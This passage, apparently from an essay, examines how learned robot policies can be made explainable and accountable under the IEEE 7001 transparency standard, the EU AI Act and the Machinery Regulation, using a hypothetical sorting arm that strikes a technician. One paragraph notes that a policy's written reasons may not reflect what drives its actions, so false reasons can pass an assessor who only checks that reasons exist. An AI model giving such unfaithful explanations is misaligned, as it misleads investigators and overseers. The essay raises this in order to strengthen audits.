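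The technician would more likely sue. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, set out what such a claimant has to prove. A claimant suing the maker must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, for example because a sensor failed or the training didn't cover the conditions in which the robot worked. A claimant suing the robot's user must usually show a breach of a duty of care. A court may therefore also want to know what the maker told the user beforehand, and whether the robot warned that someone should step in.

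Buiten and colleagues accept that a court can sometimes assign liability without knowing in detail what happened. It may be enough to establish that the maker never tested the robot for that environment. They insist only that a maker shouldn't escape liability by pleading that nobody knows what an AI will do. The EU's new product-liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, limits this defence without requiring any particular kind of explanation. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely, so a maker who can't explain the arm risks losing the case.

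### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

Certifiers and investigators need something more specific than a general right to an explanation. The engineering association IEEE has tried to provide it in its standard 7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard. IEEE published the final version in March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022).

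The draft standard defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular kind of person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to that person. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. The standard names five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor checks whether the system has the feature required for a given level.

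Suppose the sorting arm drops a red ball in the blue tray, which puzzles its user, and a week later strikes a technician who is reaching across the table. The levels would give the user and the investigator the following:

| Level | User | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual says how the arm treats balls, orbs and unfamiliar objects | A recording shows the table before and during the accident |
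| 2 | A simulation lets the user try the arm on a green ball | A log gives sensor readings, commands and motor outputs, with times |
| 3 | The arm answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a common standard and adds decisions, such as "go to the blue tray" |
| 4 | The arm answers "what would you do if I reached across?" | The log adds the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Explanations adapt continuously to the user | The makers supply tools for visualising the log |

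The draft left level 5 for users undefined, so the entry here follows *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). In the draft, the levels for investigators build on each other but those for users don't, so a robot arm could answer questions without having a manual.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore say it would be misleading to call a robot "compliant" without listing its level for each group. The right levels depend on the risk. In one of their worked examples, an imaginary company designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a robot that learned its policy should probably reach level 4.

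Level 4 is hard for a learned policy to meet. A hand-written program could log that the hue fell in the red range and that it chose the tray for that reason. A VLA has no such variable to log. If it writes out its reasoning, the makers could log the sentences, and an assessor would find a reason beside every decision. But as tests of DeepThinkVLA showed, a policy may act much the same regardless of what those sentences contain. The standard requires honesty, which rules out false reasons, but an assessor who checks only that reasons are present won't detect false ones.

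Winikoff and colleagues think the standard has too little detail on explainability, and their own scoresheet covers how reliable a system's explanations are and what its makers did to ensure this. They think an invented explanation may be worse than none. An explanation can be highly reliable if it comes directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what that part did. If a separate model produces the explanation, the makers should vary the supposed reason and check whether the behaviour changes.

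### What EU law now asks of robots

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act is binding. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes the Act's recital 27, which defines transparency broadly to cover "appropriate traceability and explainability", telling people that they are dealing with AI, and informing those who use the system about what it can and can't do. The Act's articles turn this definition into several duties, which apply to different robots.

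The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it covers AI systems designed for a genuine and direct two-way exchange with people, unless it is obvious that they are AI. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the examples. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that the duty doesn't cover assembly robots that communicate only with one another in a closed factory. It most likely doesn't cover the sorting arm either, because the arm doesn't converse with anyone.

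The European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to an explanation to people subject to a decision that an organisation took on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and policing. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects. The person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. AlgoSoc adds that the right applies only where data-protection law doesn't already provide one. If a warehouse dismissed a worker because an AI system had rated the worker's performance from the robots' recordings, the worker could ask for an explanation. The technician whom the arm struck couldn't, because no one had made a decision about the technician.

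The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which must log events automatically, be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and allow people to oversee them. The amendments of July 2026, whose text is on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

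The amendments also moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where AI in products is "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act (Council of the EU, 2026). The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on logging, log retention, transparency, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory arm will therefore get its AI rules from the Machinery Regulation, while a police robot's system for identifying people stays under the AI Act.

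Read literally, the change removes the duty to inform for high-risk AI in machinery, because Article 50 isn't among the articles that still apply to it. Oddly, a talking factory humanoid whose AI counts as high-risk could therefore be exempt from a duty that applies to a harmless companion robot.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, about a year and a half before the new AI requirements must be in place. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects to this gap. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. In this example, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

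Social Europe says that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. The regulation does lack the full set, but its safety requirements already cover autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Makers have to enable such a machine to record data about its safety system's decisions, and keep the data for a year. Where relevant, the machine should also tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. But the records are only for proving to a national authority that the machine conforms, so the forklift driver couldn't demand them. It is also debatable whether a network is "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after training.

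### Informing, logging and explaining

Suppose the technician was wearing a blue glove, and the arm moved towards it as though it were a ball. A sign saying that an AI controls the arm would satisfy a duty to inform but wouldn't help anyone understand the accident. A log would show that the glove was in view at a certain time and that the arm then moved towards it, but not why. An explanation would have to establish whether the network misidentified the glove as a ball or the arm was reaching for a real ball behind it.

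The working group behind IEEE 7001 disagreed about whether a bare log is enough. An explanation makes a log easier to use, but Winfield and colleagues report that it is also the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors. That is a good reason to require the log separately, so investigators can check the explanation against it.

None of these duties requires a robot to group objects as people do, or to have one dimension for each human concept. Neither a sign nor a log of images and motor commands depends on what is inside the network. An explanation has to use words that people understand, but engineers who experimented on the arm afterwards can supply them. Even the Machinery Regulation's phrase "what it is going to do and why" concerns what the machine communicates to its operators.

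The investigator's level 4 comes closest to such a requirement, because Winfield and colleagues expect that logging reasons would require access to the control system's internal processes. Dimensions like those of the Edinburgh model could provide that access. If the log had recorded "colour: blue, type: juggling ball" just before the accident, the investigator would have had a strong lead, but only a lead unless the part that moves the arm had used those values.

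### Three objections

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation should depend on the harm it could do, not on whether AI made it. Much AI does low-risk work, where a mistake might only put a ball in the wrong tray, and requiring all AI to be explainable would deprive us of useful systems for no good reason.

Winfield and colleagues largely agree, since they want a risk assessment to determine the levels. But a robot's risks are harder to sort in advance than a loan program's. The movement that puts a ball in a tray is harmless until someone's hand is in the way, and by then it is too late to start recording. So the duty to log has to cover a robot's ordinary movements, even if only a few ever need explaining.

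The "catch" in Robbins's title is more troubling. An explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable. But if we know them, Robbins argues, we could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

This doesn't follow for robots. We can know that the lamp's light shouldn't determine the tray without knowing how to write a program that recognises an orb from 30,000 pixel values. Rejecting a bad reason takes much less knowledge than specifying a good policy. People also may not know all the relevant considerations beforehand. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, at the University of York, gives four purposes for explanations in safety assurance: to justify a decision, to correct errors, to improve performance and to discover what significantly influences learning. Robbins's argument fits justifying a decision much better than discovering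 what influences learning.

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination, so treating it as the goal rules out other ways to achieve those ends. The first objection is fair, because roboticists have used the word to mean many different things. Regulators should act on the second by stating the end they want and letting makers choose the means. York's guidance already does something like this, since it calls for explanations "when required" and states their purpose.

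However, some of those goals require knowing what caused a robot's behavior. A test can show that π0.5 puts the wrong item in the basket. To fix the fault, engineers need to know what caused it, since the same change to the network can help in one scene and hurt in another. They need some way to find out what the policy reacted to, but they don't need to be able to read the whole model.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that we hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people, whose own reasons are often opaque too. They therefore argue that we should expect the same kind of explanation from machines as from people, in terms of beliefs and goals rather than inner workings.

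Safety investigators check people's accounts against other evidence. After an air accident, they compare the pilots' recollections with the flight recorder, which Winfield and colleagues take as their model for robots. We also have better reason to trust people than robots in new situations. A forklift driver who can spot a colleague in one warehouse can almost certainly do so in another, whereas well-known VLAs have failed when testers moved objects slightly. Testers can also run tests on a robot that they can't run on a person, such as repeating exactly the same moment a thousand times, so it is fair to expect more evidence about the robot.

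Zerilli and colleagues are more convincing about the form an explanation should take. Buiten and colleagues cite a study in which engineers themselves wanted to know what a system believed and what it was trying to do. An explanation of this kind, such as "It took the glove for a ball", is more useful to a court than a list of weights, provided it is true.

### Testing, guarding and recording

All three objections suggest that we could make robots safe and their makers answerable without understanding the policy. Wachter and colleagues mentioned certification before use and audits that compare a system's inputs with its outputs. They considered it an open question whether such "black box" methods would satisfy the law.

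Testing can establish how often a robot fails, but showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the arm hits someone in fewer than one in 100,000 movements, a certifier would need about 300,000 movements without a hit. At one movement every ten seconds, that takes five weeks. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety* to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers.

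A five-week test is feasible, but its result holds only for conditions like those tested. If nobody wore a blue glove, the 300,000 movements provide no evidence of how the arm reacts to one. An engineer who knew that the arm picks out balls mainly by colour would think of testing gloves. Explanation therefore complements testing, because knowing what a policy reacts to helps a certifier decide which tests to run.

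A guard avoids much of this difficulty. A light barrier can cut the arm's power whenever anything crosses the edge of the table, and a certifier can approve the barrier without understanding the network. For a factory arm, this is probably better protection than any explanation. But a guard works only where a simple sensor can detect the danger, and a light barrier can't distinguish a robot handing a child a wooden spoon from one handing over a carving knife.

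A log doesn't explain anything by itself, but investigators can do more with a robot's log than with an aircraft's, because they can run the policy again. Omeiza and Kunze quote a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that people should be able to interrogate an autonomous system after an incident, using data stored from before, during and after it. With the sorting arm, investigators could feed the recorded images back into the network, check that it produces the same movement, and then edit the glove in the images. If the arm still reaches for a blue cloth but doesn't reach for a brown glove, it was reacting to the colour. This gives the technician a tested answer to "why did it go for my hand?", even if nobody can interpret any dimension of the network.

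Policies like π0.5 start each movement from random numbers, so the log for such a replay has to include those numbers as well as the camera images. Investigators also need the network exactly as it was on the day of the accident. Winfield and colleagues don't mention keeping a copy in the levels they describe for investigators, so a maker could reach level 5 and still make a replay impossible by updating the arm overnight.
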